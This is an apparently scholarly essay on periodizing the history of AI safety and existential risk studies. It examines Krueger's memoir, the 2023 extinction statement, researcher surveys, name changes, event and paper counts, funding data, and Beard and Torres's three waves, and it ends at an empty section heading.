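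Krueger's earlier statements offer a better check. In *Current Issues in AI Safety*, a talk from his time as a professor at Cambridge, he gave a shorter history in which modern concerns began about twenty years before the talk, reached machine learning about ten years before it, and came to their next turning point with ChatGPT. The memoir puts the turn among researchers a year or more earlier. In *Facing AI extinction*, an April 2023 comment for *New Scientist*, he wrote that many researchers still played down the danger, and asked why more experts were not speaking up. In the memoir, he concedes that the change "wasn't everyone" but says the sceptics had lost heart by 2022, and the article gives no sign of that.

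Krueger also has a stake in the story. Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that Krueger thinks human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course, and that his organization, Evitable, campaigns to end the race to build superintelligence. He may still remember accurately, but a larger problem is that his colleagues knew his views. By 2021 he had been arguing about extinction for years, so professors who were frightened of it were more likely to go to him than those who had never thought about it.

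Other people remember a similar change. Naomi Saphra, who studies how neural networks work internally, told Transformer in *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that academics used to regard alignment researchers as they would someone "trying to recruit you to their religion", much as Krueger felt people treated him like a cult member. She now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Adam Gleave, who runs the research organization FAR.AI, says in the talk *AGI Safety* that the shift came in 2016, when theoretical problems became more concrete, leading developers started safety teams and machine learning academics paid more attention. Gleave is describing the acceptance of a research topic, which Krueger also dates to 2016. Neither Gleave nor Saphra confirms that researchers became afraid in 2021 and 2022.

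### The 2023 Statement on AI Risk

The event that Krueger's series leads up to is much better documented. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatures from AI executives, researchers and engineers, including Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Yann LeCun of Meta, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, had not signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader from Meta had signed.

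Krueger told the Canadian parliamentarians that he "initiated" the Statement, while the Center for AI Safety said in a newsletter that it wrote it. Both can be true if he proposed the idea and the Center's staff drafted the text. The Center lists him among the signatories. Neither the press release nor Roose mentions a larger role for him, but neither contradicts his claim.

30 May 2023 is an unusually firm date in the history of the field's standing, because anyone can look up who signed and the Center checked signatures by email or personal contact. Some of the signatories had clearly changed their minds. Bengio had dismissed such worries on Canadian radio after *Superintelligence* was published. Hinton, who left Google that May to speak freely, had thought that AI smarter than people was thirty to fifty years away or more, but said he no longer did.

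The Statement does not show how likely its signatories thought extinction was. It gave no details of the risks, their severity or the remedy, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out. People who put the chance of extinction at 1% or at 50% could both sign it. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that the Statement was kept short to unite experts who disagreed about the details.

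Hendrycks also called the Statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. If so, it marked a change in what people were willing to say. Krueger similarly says that extinction was a taboo topic and that researchers feared that raising it would hurt their careers. But in the memoir he also describes people changing their minds. Distinguishing new beliefs from a new willingness to speak requires evidence of what researchers thought when they could answer anonymously.

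### What the surveys found

AI Impacts has collected such evidence by surveying researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 it received answers from 352 researchers, or 21% of those it contacted. In 2022 it received answers from 738 (17%). In 2023, after expanding from two venues to six, it received answers from 2,778 (15%). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the results.

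For one question, researchers had to suppose that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then assign probabilities totaling 100% to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later surveys added questions about the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

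| Outcome | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome | Median 5% | Median 5%, mean 14% | Median 5%, mean 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | – | Median 5%, mean 15.7% | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | – | Median 10%, mean 20.5% | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| The same, from future AI advances within 100 years | – | – | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |

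The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. In 2023, one researcher in ten put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or more.

The median stayed at 5% between the first survey and the second, in summer 2022, which suggests that typical researchers did not grow much more afraid in 2021 and 2022. It was still 5% in autumn 2023, after ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the Statement, while the mean for extremely bad outcomes fell. The share of researchers who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance dropped from 48% to 38%.

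A survey by another team gives Krueger some support. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that in 2019 machine learning researchers gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 2% and a mean of 7%. Both figures had at least doubled by 2022, about when he noticed the change. But comparing the surveys this way also implies that the median fell from 5% to 2% between 2016 and 2019, and people don't remember researchers becoming less worried in those years. Differences of this size may come from who answered each survey.

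Other answers fit Krueger's account better. The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. In the 2023 survey, 54% called the alignment problem very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now. This is close to the attitude Krueger describes from 2020 onward, when researchers accepted that alignment was a problem but not that it was an emergency.

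The surveys also strongly suggest that many sceptics remained. In 2023, 55% of those asked thought that concerns about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. So the surveys support Krueger on the rise of safety as a topic, but not on a widespread rise in fear.

### How far to trust the 5%

Critics have suggested that people worried about AI were more willing to take part in the survey. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, answers that the 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Only about a tenth of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject also gave a median of 5%.

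That last comparison is the most convincing, because someone who can barely remember thinking about a subject is unlikely to take a survey out of concern for it. Self-selected groups answer very differently. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard event on AI risk before it began, and their median answer to nearly the same question was about 50%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of forecasters with views common in the AI safety community, three-quarters of whom put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. A person's impression of what "researchers" think can therefore depend heavily on which groups they spend time with.

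The exact figure is still doubtful. Researchers gave a median probability of 10% for extinction from losing control of AI but only 5% for extinction from AI advances of any kind, even though the second includes the first. Different people answered the two questions, and a specific danger may be easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. Those who first saw example odds of rare events gave much lower estimates.

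Such effects matter less for a trend, because AI Impacts kept its wording almost the same from year to year. Small samples are a bigger problem, since only 149 people answered the general extinction question in 2022. The results are consistent with the true mean having risen four percentage points by 2023, or having fallen three.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. Grace's *FAQ*, which AI Impacts posted on 31 October 2025, still described the results as "coming soon".

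### Why the median might stay flat

The surveys detected a change of opinion between 2022 and 2023, when forecasts of human-level AI moved thirteen years closer. The flat median therefore needs an explanation other than respondents repeating their answers out of habit.

Perhaps researchers had always thought the risk was about 5% and only later felt free to discuss it with colleagues. This would reconcile the surveys with both Krueger's memories and Hendrycks's "coming-out". It would also explain the odd conversations in 2016. A stranger who was "not really" worried about the end of the world might have written 5% on an anonymous form that year, because people often put a number on a danger without much thought.

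Turnover could also hide a real change. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years, so most could not have answered as established researchers in 2016. Krueger noticed the change among professors who had been in the field at least as long as he had. If those professors became more worried while many unworried newcomers joined, the overall median could stay the same.

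Two changes of mind could also have cancelled each other out. Researchers came to expect powerful AI sooner, which might have made them more worried, but ChatGPT's mostly helpful behaviour might have made AI look easier to control. In all three surveys, the median respondent thought there was about an even chance that the argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own improvement, was broadly correct.

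The taboo explanation has the most testimony supporting it, but the turnover explanation would be the easiest to test. *Forecasting AI Progress* resurveyed some people who had answered in 2016 and found no significant change in when they expected various advances. A similar panel covering 2019 to 2023 that included the question about extremely bad outcomes would show whether individual researchers had changed their minds.

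### From Friendly AI to AI security

Part of the acceptance that Krueger describes came from a change of name. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, he says that people concerned about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. He sees this as an effort to make their work respectable by grouping it with problems such as preventing self-driving car crashes. The "Respectful Response" era began a year later. Researchers who had scoffed at talk of superintelligence could now welcome AI safety without changing their minds about superintelligence.

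The survey question about priorities has the same ambiguity. It defined AI safety research as any work aimed mainly at minimizing potential risks from AI systems, and its examples included both making algorithms easier to interpret and studying long-term existential risks. In 2023 some respondents saw a version that also mentioned bias in AI models, but their answers did not differ significantly from the others. The rise from 49% to 70% shows growing support for a broad subject that includes preventing extinction as one part.

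The history can also be divided by the field's name. "Friendly AI" is the oldest of the main names. It dates from Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, and MIRI was still using it in 2013. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, says he coined "AI safety" in 2010. This does not conflict with Krueger's date, because a term can take years to be generally adopted after its first use. One earlier use of the term would disprove Yampolskiy's claim, but testing Krueger's would require counting how often people used it each year.

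"AI alignment" spread at about the same time as "AI safety". It named the narrower problem of keeping a superintelligent system from pursuing goals that conflict with those of its creators or humanity. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger wrote that "alignment" had become the more popular term and was more specific to existential risk. By 2026 the associations had reversed. A researcher told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Commercial work on language models had made alignment sound practical, and "safety" had again become shorthand for preventing extinction.

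Some researchers adopted "AI existential safety" because "AI safety" had become too broad. Krueger contributed to this change with *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES), a 2020 paper he wrote with Andrew Critch that is listed in *Timeline of AI safety*. He later worked at Britain's AI Safety Institute alongside Yarin Gal, who used "AI safety" but not "AI existential safety". Two people in the same post at a "safety" institute could therefore disagree about whether their work concerned extinction.

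Governments then began to drop the word "safety". In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and help with making weapons, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Department of Commerce turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Krueger blames the Trump administration and technology interests for linking "safety" with "wokeness", which he thinks was easier because early work on language models had often dealt with racial and gender bias. His explanation fits the American decision better than the British one, which a Labour government made, though that government also distanced its institute from work on bias.

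The renamings are weak evidence that either institute's staff changed what they did. A historian who ended an era in 2025 because of the new names would still have to show that budgets, tests or powers had changed. The same caution applies to 2015, when a new name brought together people who had been working on quite different problems.

### Old work under new names

Later names can also make the past look more continuous than it was, as *Timeline of AI safety* shows. Its old web address contains the words "friendly artificial intelligence", which suggests that it began under that name. The current title puts SIAI's early plan to build a benevolent, self-improving machine in the same field as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the government institutes of 2023. These efforts do have links, including some of the same people and funders. But a reader who sees only the current title may assume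 that everyone on the list had the same goal, when SIAI set out to build the kind of machine that others later wanted to restrain.

Burden and colleagues' history of "AI existential safety" goes further back, to Turing. That name became common only around 2020, and neither Turing nor Good used it. By Skinner's test, it may be a fair description of Good's paper, since Good might well have accepted it. But it doesn't imply that Good belonged to a community of existential safety researchers, because none existed in 1965.

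New names can also hide continuity. A researcher at MIRI could move from "Friendly AI" to "AI alignment" while working on the same problem, and someone searching for papers on alignment would miss the earlier ones. A careful history uses the name people used at the time and adds the modern one where it helps. Mattila, for example, uses the name from the time in writing that Krueger left Britain's "AI Safety Institute" in early 2024, about a year before it was renamed.

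## Eras drawn from a table of 323 events

Krueger's eras depend on what other researchers happened to say to him. A table published in July 2026 lists 323 dated events from 2005 to June 2026, which historians can count instead. Its compiler thought the usual story of the field was too tidy. In that story, a few philosophers worried about superintelligence until language models arrived, and then many researchers turned to alignment.

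Each row records one event, such as a new institute, grant, paper or law, and gives a primary source for it. The row also lists the year, the person or organization involved, any sum of money, and the compiler's confidence in the entry. Every event belongs to one of 18 "directions", which include governance, agent foundations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network). The table uses "AI safety" broadly, covering the EU's AI Act and companies that sell security for AI systems as well as institutes concerned with human extinction.

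The compiler also counted papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post their work before formal publication. These yearly counts come from keyword searches and are separate from the 323 events.

### The same table cut twice

The compiler divided the table into six eras for one figure and into five epochs for the written history.

| Six eras | Five epochs |
|---|---|
| Prehistory, 2005–2012 | Prehistory and birth, 2005–2013 |
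| Founding phase, 2013–2016 | Institutionalization and the first big funder, 2014–2019 |
| Institutionalization, 2017–2019 | (part of the epoch above) |
| Prosaic turn, 2020–2021 | Prosaic turn, 2020–2021 |
| Scale and ChatGPT, 2022–2023 | ChatGPT and the FTX collapse, 2022–2023 |
| Consolidation, 2024–2026 | Consolidation, 2024–2026 |

Both versions have boundaries at the start of 2020, 2022 and 2024. Neither follows a stated statistical rule. The labels refer in turn to money, research methods and public attention, so the criterion changes from one epoch to the next, much as it does in Rice and Naik's periods. The second epoch mainly covers the arrival of money. Its turning point is the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015, a year after the epoch begins.

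The two versions also give the first era different sizes. If it ends in 2012, it has five events, all of them foundings:

- the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI, both dated 2005
- DeepMind in 2010
- the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011
- the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, in 2012

If the era ends in 2013, it has nine events. Three of the four extra events are the opening of two more institutes and MIRI's turn to mathematical research. The count of five leaves out grants and other payments, and it is unclear whether the count of nine does too. The two counts are probably comparable, because the table lists almost no payments before 2014, but the fourth extra event could be a funder's statement. Either way, moving the boundary by one year nearly doubles the number of events in the era.

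### Six events out of nine

The compiler's main finding about research is a shift from philosophy to experiments. The category "Foundations and strategy" covers agent foundations, forecasting, research on how machines could learn human values, and broad thinking about humanity's future. Its share of events fell from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while the share for technical safety work rose to about 60%.

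Foundational work became a much smaller part of the field, but the table does not show that there was less of it. It accounts for 67% of the nine events in the first nine years, or six events. In the last epoch, which covers two and a half years, it accounts for 6% of the 82 events that are not payments, or about five.

The first percentage, 67%, is based on so few events that small omissions change it a great deal. *Timeline of AI safety* lists Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* and a chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, both from 2008. Adding those two would raise the share to 8 out of 11, or 73%. Adding the 2005 symposium on machine ethics and the book *Moral Machines* instead would lower it to 55%. No reasonable addition would bring it near 6%, so the fall in share is real.

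Staff numbers support the same conclusion. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a survey of organizations posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that active technical safety organizations had 620 full-time staff, only eight of them at organizations classed under agent foundations. MIRI, which had long led that work, switched from technical research to communications and policy in 2024.

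A research direction with no recent events in the table may still be very active. The last event for reward modelling, the technique at the centre of RLHF, is from 2017, but the compiler's search for papers on RLHF and closely related methods found 25 from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025. Researchers no longer treated the method as news because AI companies used it routinely.

### How thoroughly each year was searched

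The compiler warns that the number of events listed for a year reflects how thoroughly they collected events from that year, and recommends money and publications as better guides to real activity. They relied on retrospectives, which mention what people still remember, for the period up to 2015, but made several passes through original sources for recent years.

The table's research milestones for 2024 and 2025 come from an annual review of technical safety work by Arb Research. For the latest one, reviewers went through every arXiv paper on alignment, every post on the Alignment Forum and a year's worth of Twitter. They gathered more than 2,000 links and kept about 700. This was only the third edition, so no similar review existed for 2008. A minor result from 2025 was therefore more likely to reach the table than one from 2008, which somebody had to remember.

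Uneven collection also affects the compiler's claim that 2024 was a record year for new organizations, with 24 founded, against 7 in 2025. The drop is poor evidence of a slowdown. The compiler took many of the organizations from *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, which has 26 rows dated 2024 and 7 dated 2025. When a reader noticed that growth seemed to be levelling off, the analysis's author replied that it was still only September 2025.

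The record itself looks sounder, since the forum list, with duplicate rows removed, has 16 organizations founded in 2022, 16 in 2023 and 25 in 2024. (The 2024 figure excludes MIRI, which is listed as a new advocacy group because its mission changed.) But 13 of the 15 technical groups founded in 2024 had six or fewer staff. The author found organizations through Google and an AI research tool and then checked their websites, so the list probably misses some older groups that have since closed.

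Total staff is a better measure of growth than the number of foundings, which counts a group of two the same as a group of fifty. By the same author's estimates, the number of full-time staff rose from about 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. One reader objected, and the author agreed, that this count misses many people who do safety research outside AI safety organizations, especially in universities.

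### Did governments overtake philanthropy?

The compiler also finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. The table itemizes 79 grants worth $764 million in total, with about $128 million for 2014–2019, $242 million for 2022–2023 and $335 million from 2024 on. Over the whole period, philanthropic funders gave $415 million and governments gave $339 million, so if governments did overtake philanthropy, it was only in the later years.

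It also depends on how the compiler counted government money. Britain's £100 million for its Foundation Model Taskforce, about $125 million at the compiler's exchange rate, makes up roughly half of the total for 2022–2023. That figure is the announced budget rather than the amount spent. Canada's $36.5 million covers five years, and Australia's $19.7 million covers four.

The compiler was stricter with the FTX Future Fund, which promised about $160 million at its launch. The table includes only the $18.7 million in named grants that the fund made before it collapsed. If the compiler had also counted government money only as it was spent, the jump in 2023 would have been smaller.

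The philanthropic figures are incomplete too. The table gives annual totals for Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, only up to 2024. Manifund, a grant-making platform, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants for 2025 at $409 million, more than all the government money in the table combined. According to a footnote in *AI safety funder bulletin*, the forum version of Manifund's list, this figure includes the public grants of two funds. One of them covers catastrophic risks in general, so some of the money may have gone to other causes. The figure also leaves out private grants.

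So governments did become major funders in 2023, but in 2025 philanthropy was probably ahead again. Manifund expects Coefficient Giving to donate about $1 billion in 2026 and the OpenAI Foundation $250 million. Future giving may depend on the stock market, since Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of money won't arrive until two AI companies sell shares to the public.

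How the compiler classified grants also affects which directions look well funded. They counted Britain's taskforce as field-building, but put the Canadian and Australian institutes under evaluations, the testing of AI systems for dangerous abilities. This partly explains why evaluations went from no itemized grants before 2024 to almost $97 million. Interpretability appears to have received only about $1 million, mainly because the grant total leaves out researchers' pay at companies such as Anthropic and investment in start-ups.

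### Where five numbers put the boundary

The compiler's most reliable series counts each arXiv paper once if it contains at least one of a set of phrases specific to AI safety. The figures for five years are enough to show how a boundary between eras depends on the rule used to find it.

| Year | Papers | Ratio to the year before | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 351 | – | – |
| 2022 | 427 | 1.22 | 76 |
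| 2023 | 890 | 2.08 | 463 |
| 2024 | 2,191 | 2.46 | 1,301 |
| 2025 | 3,813 | 1.74 | 1,622 |

One rule is to start a new era in the year when the number of papers grew most relative to the year before. That was 2024, with 2,191 ÷ 890 = 2.46 times as many papers as 2023. Another rule is to use the year with the largest absolute increase. That was 2025, when the number of papers rose by 3,813 − 2,191 = 1,622. Both versions of the scheme instead begin their ChatGPT era in 2022, which had the smallest growth of the four years by either measure.

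A historian could also look for the year when the growth rate rose most. This third rule gives a different answer, 2023, when the rate went from 22% to 108%.

The rules give different results because the first compares ratios and the second compares increases. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers one year, then 200, 400 and 800 in the next three. The ratio is always 2, so there is no break under the first rule. The increases are 100, 200 and 400, so the break falls in the latest year under the second. While a field keeps growing like this, anyone who looks for the largest increase will conclude that a new era has just begun.

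*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* found that an exponential curve fits the number of technical safety organizations from 2010 to 2025, with growth of about 24% a year. On an ordinary graph, any exponential curve looks slow at first and rapid later, which is how the paper describes growth before and after 2020. If the curve is right, the percentage growth rate did not change in 2020 or any other year in the period.

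Other series can show whether the break in the paper counts is specific to one search. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, based on their titles and abstracts. The number of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 101 in 2023, 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025. The next table applies the first two rules to these papers and to two of the compiler's narrower searches.

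| Series | Year of largest ratio | Year of largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| All safety papers on arXiv | 2024 (2.46) | 2025 (1,622) |
| RLHF and related methods on arXiv | 2023 (6.40) | 2025 (767) |
| Interpretability on arXiv | 2025 (2.56) | 2025 (400) |
| Safety papers at three conferences, to 2025 | 2024 (3.66) | 2025 (374) |
| Safety's share of all papers at those conferences, to 2025 | 2024 (2.7) | 2024 (2.6 percentage points) |

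The two rules give different years, 2024 and 2025, for the largest change in the number of safety papers at the conferences. The same was true of the broad arXiv search, though the two studies identified safety papers quite differently. As a share of all accepted papers, safety rose from 1.5% to 4.2% in 2024, the largest change by either rule. Part of the large increase in the 2025 count came from the rapid growth of the conferences.

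2024 is the best-supported year for a history of how much attention machine learning researchers paid to safety. Much of the work behind the jump must have started in 2023, because researchers submit papers months before a conference.

In the same conference data, five of the nine safety papers in 2019 were linked to a safety organization or funder that the study tracked, but only 150 of 954 were in 2026. Most of the growth came from researchers outside the institutions that usually appear in histories of the field, so a table of known organizations can miss it.

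The definition of safety research also affects the date. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, an analysis from a project that tracks research worldwide, used a very broad definition and found about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, with an especially big jump in 2023. Its data end that year, so it could not have found a later break. Similarly, *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020), a statistical study of the field's literature, could not have found a break after 2020.

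In keyword searches, new vocabulary can also look like new work. The compiler notes that "agent foundations" hardly appears on arXiv before 2024, although the research is much older. Some of the growth in the broad search may likewise come from people adopting the label "AI safety" for work they would have done anyway. The conference study is less prone to this error because its classifier used whole abstracts and did not need a particular phrase.

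### What a 2005 start leaves out

The table dates MIRI's founding to 2005, the year the compiler says the organization, then called SIAI, turned to the risks of AI. This leaves out SIAI's first five years, when it aimed to build a friendly AI, so a reader of the table would think MIRI had always studied risk.

*Timeline of AI safety* has eight entries for 2000–2004, including SIAI's founding, *Creating Friendly AI*, Bostrom's paperclip paper, Posner's book on catastrophes and Bill Hibbard's *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2002). The table omits everything from Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good to Vernor Vinge, so the "prehistory" in its first era is the early history of a few institutes.

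The table is sparse even after 2005. The compiler describes 2005–2012 as a period of foundings alone, with no papers. *Timeline of AI safety* has 18 entries for the same years, including six publications, one of them Omohundro's paper. It also lists the 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly machine intelligence might take off. The claim that the first era had institutions but no literature therefore results from what the compiler collected.

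A later start is defensible for studying funding, since the table records almost no funding before 2014. It is much harder to defend for the finding about philosophy and experiments, because the table lacks the early theoretical work that would show how the field began.

### Whether data can choose a boundary

A historian who uses data to choose a boundary still has to decide what to count, how to define AI safety, which years to include and what kind of change matters. The same five paper counts support a boundary in 2023, 2024 or 2025 under three different rules. The counts cannot determine which rule is right, because that depends on whether the historian cares about the speed of growth, its size or the moment it changed.

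Data are more useful for testing a boundary that someone has already proposed. If ChatGPT started a new era in research, the number of papers should have grown faster soon after its release on 30 November 2022. It did, growing 22% in 2022 and 108% in 2023. The compiler's era starts in January 2022, eleven months before the event it is named after, and these figures suggest that a boundary at the end of that year would fit the papers better. Yearly counts cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of GPT-4.

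The same kind of test gives weaker support to the prosaic turn of 2020–2021. The number of interpretability papers doubled in 2021, but only from about 34 to 69, and there were just 25 on RLHF. Paper counts are a poor test of this change because it began inside a few companies. The case for the boundary has to rest on what companies were building and on new organizations such as Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control.

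A historian could base the eras more on the data by choosing the series and the rule for dividing it before seeing the next figures. Safety's share of conference papers rose by 2.6 percentage points in 2024 and by 2.3 in 2026, but the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS, one of the three conferences. If safety's share at NeurIPS is high enough, 2026 will replace 2024 as the year with the largest increase.

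## Eras by values: three waves of existential risk studies

*Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) divides the history of existential risk studies into a prehistory and three "waves", using values as the main criterion. Values show what people hoped to protect, which paper counts do not measure. The field is wider than AI safety and also covers nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids. SJ Beard and Émile Torres, who were both researchers in the field, first published the scheme as a report in 2020, and their history ends in that year.

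An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. People disagree about what that potential is, so the definition changes from wave to wave. Beard and Torres distinguish the waves by this definition and by researchers' values, ways of classifying risks, and methods. They number the waves, but descriptive names are easier to follow.

| | Transhumanist wave, from 2002 | Effective altruist wave, after 2009 | Systems wave, from about 2014 |
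|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | A threat to intelligent life from Earth or to its potential | An event that loses a large fraction of expected value | Looser, often just extinction or the collapse of civilization |
| Values | Transhumanism and total utilitarianism | Doing the most good, often for the far future | Several ethical views, with more concern for people alive now |
| Classification | By outcome and by cause | By how neglected, tractable and important a problem is | By hazard, vulnerability and exposure |
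| Methods | Tracing each cause to a disaster | Expected value and subjective probability | Systems theory and disaster studies |
| Main worry about AI | A superintelligence with the wrong goal | The same, as a problem few people work on | Malicious use and AI's effects on society |

### Novelists and concerned scientists

The prehistory of existential risk studies consists of work by fiction writers and by scientists alarmed by their own fields. The scientists focused mostly on nuclear weapons. In 1955, Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. In 1983, Carl Sagan and four colleagues modelled a "nuclear winter", in which soot from firestorms blocks out the sun.

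AI plays a small part in Beard and Torres's history. I. J. Good's 1965 paper appears only in a footnote to a list of threats that scientists had identified by the early 2000s. Beard and Torres refer readers to *Timeline of AI safety* for early stories about dangerous machines, so they may have inherited some of Luke Muehlhauser's choices. They describe Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* as the first story in which misaligned machines cause human extinction, but the machines in that story keep people alive.

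### The transhumanist wave

Existential risk studies began as a field with Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. Earlier writers had mostly studied one threat at a time. Bostrom considered them together, and included anything that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth, even if nobody died.

Two values made that potential enormous. Total utilitarians want as much well-being in the universe as possible, so they think a universe with more happy people is better. Transhumanists expect people with enhanced bodies and minds to live far better lives than anyone does now. In 2003 Bostrom supposed that our local supercluster of galaxies has 10¹³ stars and that each could support 10¹⁰ people, which gives 10²³ people per century. Simulating human minds on computers would raise the figure to 10³⁸.

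These values made AI both a hope and a threat, because it could either bring about this future or prevent it. Bostrom's paper, echoing Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a superintelligence that turns the solar system into a calculating device to solve a mathematical problem, a forerunner of the paperclip example.

The definition also affects what people should do about AI. Cremer and Kemp (2021) point out in *Democratising Risk* that it counts a fair and sustainable society that lasts a billion years without major technological progress as an existential catastrophe, as it does extinction in a nuclear war. A permanent ban on superintelligent machines might lead to such a society, so people who accept the definition have a reason to oppose a ban. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would not have that reason.

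Researchers in this wave usually listed possible causes of disaster and traced how each could lead to extinction. Some also used the "doomsday argument", which doesn't depend on any particular cause:

1. Treat yourself as a random sample of all the humans who will ever live. About 100 billion have lived so far, on the higher estimates.
2. If the final total is 200 billion, the chance of being among the first 100 billion is one in two.
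3. If the final total is 100 trillion, the chance is one in a thousand.
4. Your place in history therefore favours the smaller total by 500 to 1, before you consider any other evidence.

Beard and Torres report that people outside the field are generally sceptical of this reasoning.

The 2002 boundary fits the change in definitions better than the change in methods. John Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996) had already traced risks to their causes and defended the doomsday argument at length. The first AI organization, SIAI, also predates the boundary. Beard and Torres say that Yudkowsky founded it in 2005, but it dates from 2000, two years before the paper that supposedly started the field.

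### Effective altruism and longtermism

The next wave grew out of effective altruism. The movement took shape after the philosopher Toby Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, an organization whose members give a significant share of their income to effective charities. Its early members concentrated on global poverty and diseases such as malaria. Some then reasoned that most people who will ever live will live in the future, so protecting the future could help the most people. The view that the far future matters greatly now became known as longtermism. Effective altruists did not have to be transhumanists, but most who joined existential risk studies still wanted to maximize value.

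In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of "a large fraction of expected value". An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

Bostrom had used this method to argue for reducing existential risk. If there is a 1% chance that the future could contain 10⁵⁴ years of life, reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, is worth 10⁵⁴ × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³² years of life. By comparison, if everyone alive today lived to 100, their lives would total fewer than 10¹² years.

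Beard and Torres note that a critic can take such a result as a reason to reject longtermism. In a related puzzle, "Pascal's mugging", a stranger claims to be able to create immense well-being or suffering. If the stakes are high enough, people who follow the method must do whatever the stranger asks, however unlikely the claim.

Effective altruists ranked AI highly among the problems they compared. To do so, they needed to think only that few people were working on it and that more work could help, even if they didn't consider it the most likely cause of extinction. Cremer and Kemp found that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and more than $37 million for global catastrophic risks. AI received about 59% of the total, though not all of the AI money went to existential risks.

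These grants show that the movement's money mattered, but 2009 is too early a boundary for AI safety. For an era defined by AI safety's connection to the movement, a better starting point is between 2013, when Muehlhauser listed the movement's focus areas, and 2016, when Open Philanthropy made AI a priority.

The scheme divides eras by changes in ethics and funding, and never by the arrival of an AI system. This is reasonable for existential risk studies, which also covers risks such as volcanoes. But as a history of AI safety it leaves out an important cause, because deep learning also changed people's minds about the danger, including David Krueger's.

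### From hazards to systems

Researchers from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy brought other methods to the field. Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Cedervall Lauta and Matthijs Maas distinguished between hazards, vulnerabilities and exposures. In a volcanic disaster, the eruption is the hazard, the world's dependence on harvests is a vulnerability, and the loss of sunlight is the exposure that connects the two. Even a small shock can bring down a vulnerable society, so looking only for hazards large enough to kill everyone would miss some of the danger.

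Earlier work on AI concentrated on losing control of a superintelligence. Researchers in the systems wave also study "medium-term" risks, which arise as more powerful AI interacts with society and include malicious use. They also question whether dangerous technology is inevitable, asking why humanity couldn't stop the research if a misaligned superintelligence would mean doom by default.

The lawyer and philosopher Karin Kuhlemann called AI one of the field's "sexy" risks, which strike suddenly, fit neatly into existing disciplines and flatter human ingenuity. She wanted more attention for "unsexy" risks such as soil erosion and overfishing. In her view, an existential catastrophe would be bad because it would harm living people, not because it would prevent future lives. On this view, smaller disasters matter more, and the field has less reason to give AI special attention.

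### How separate the waves are

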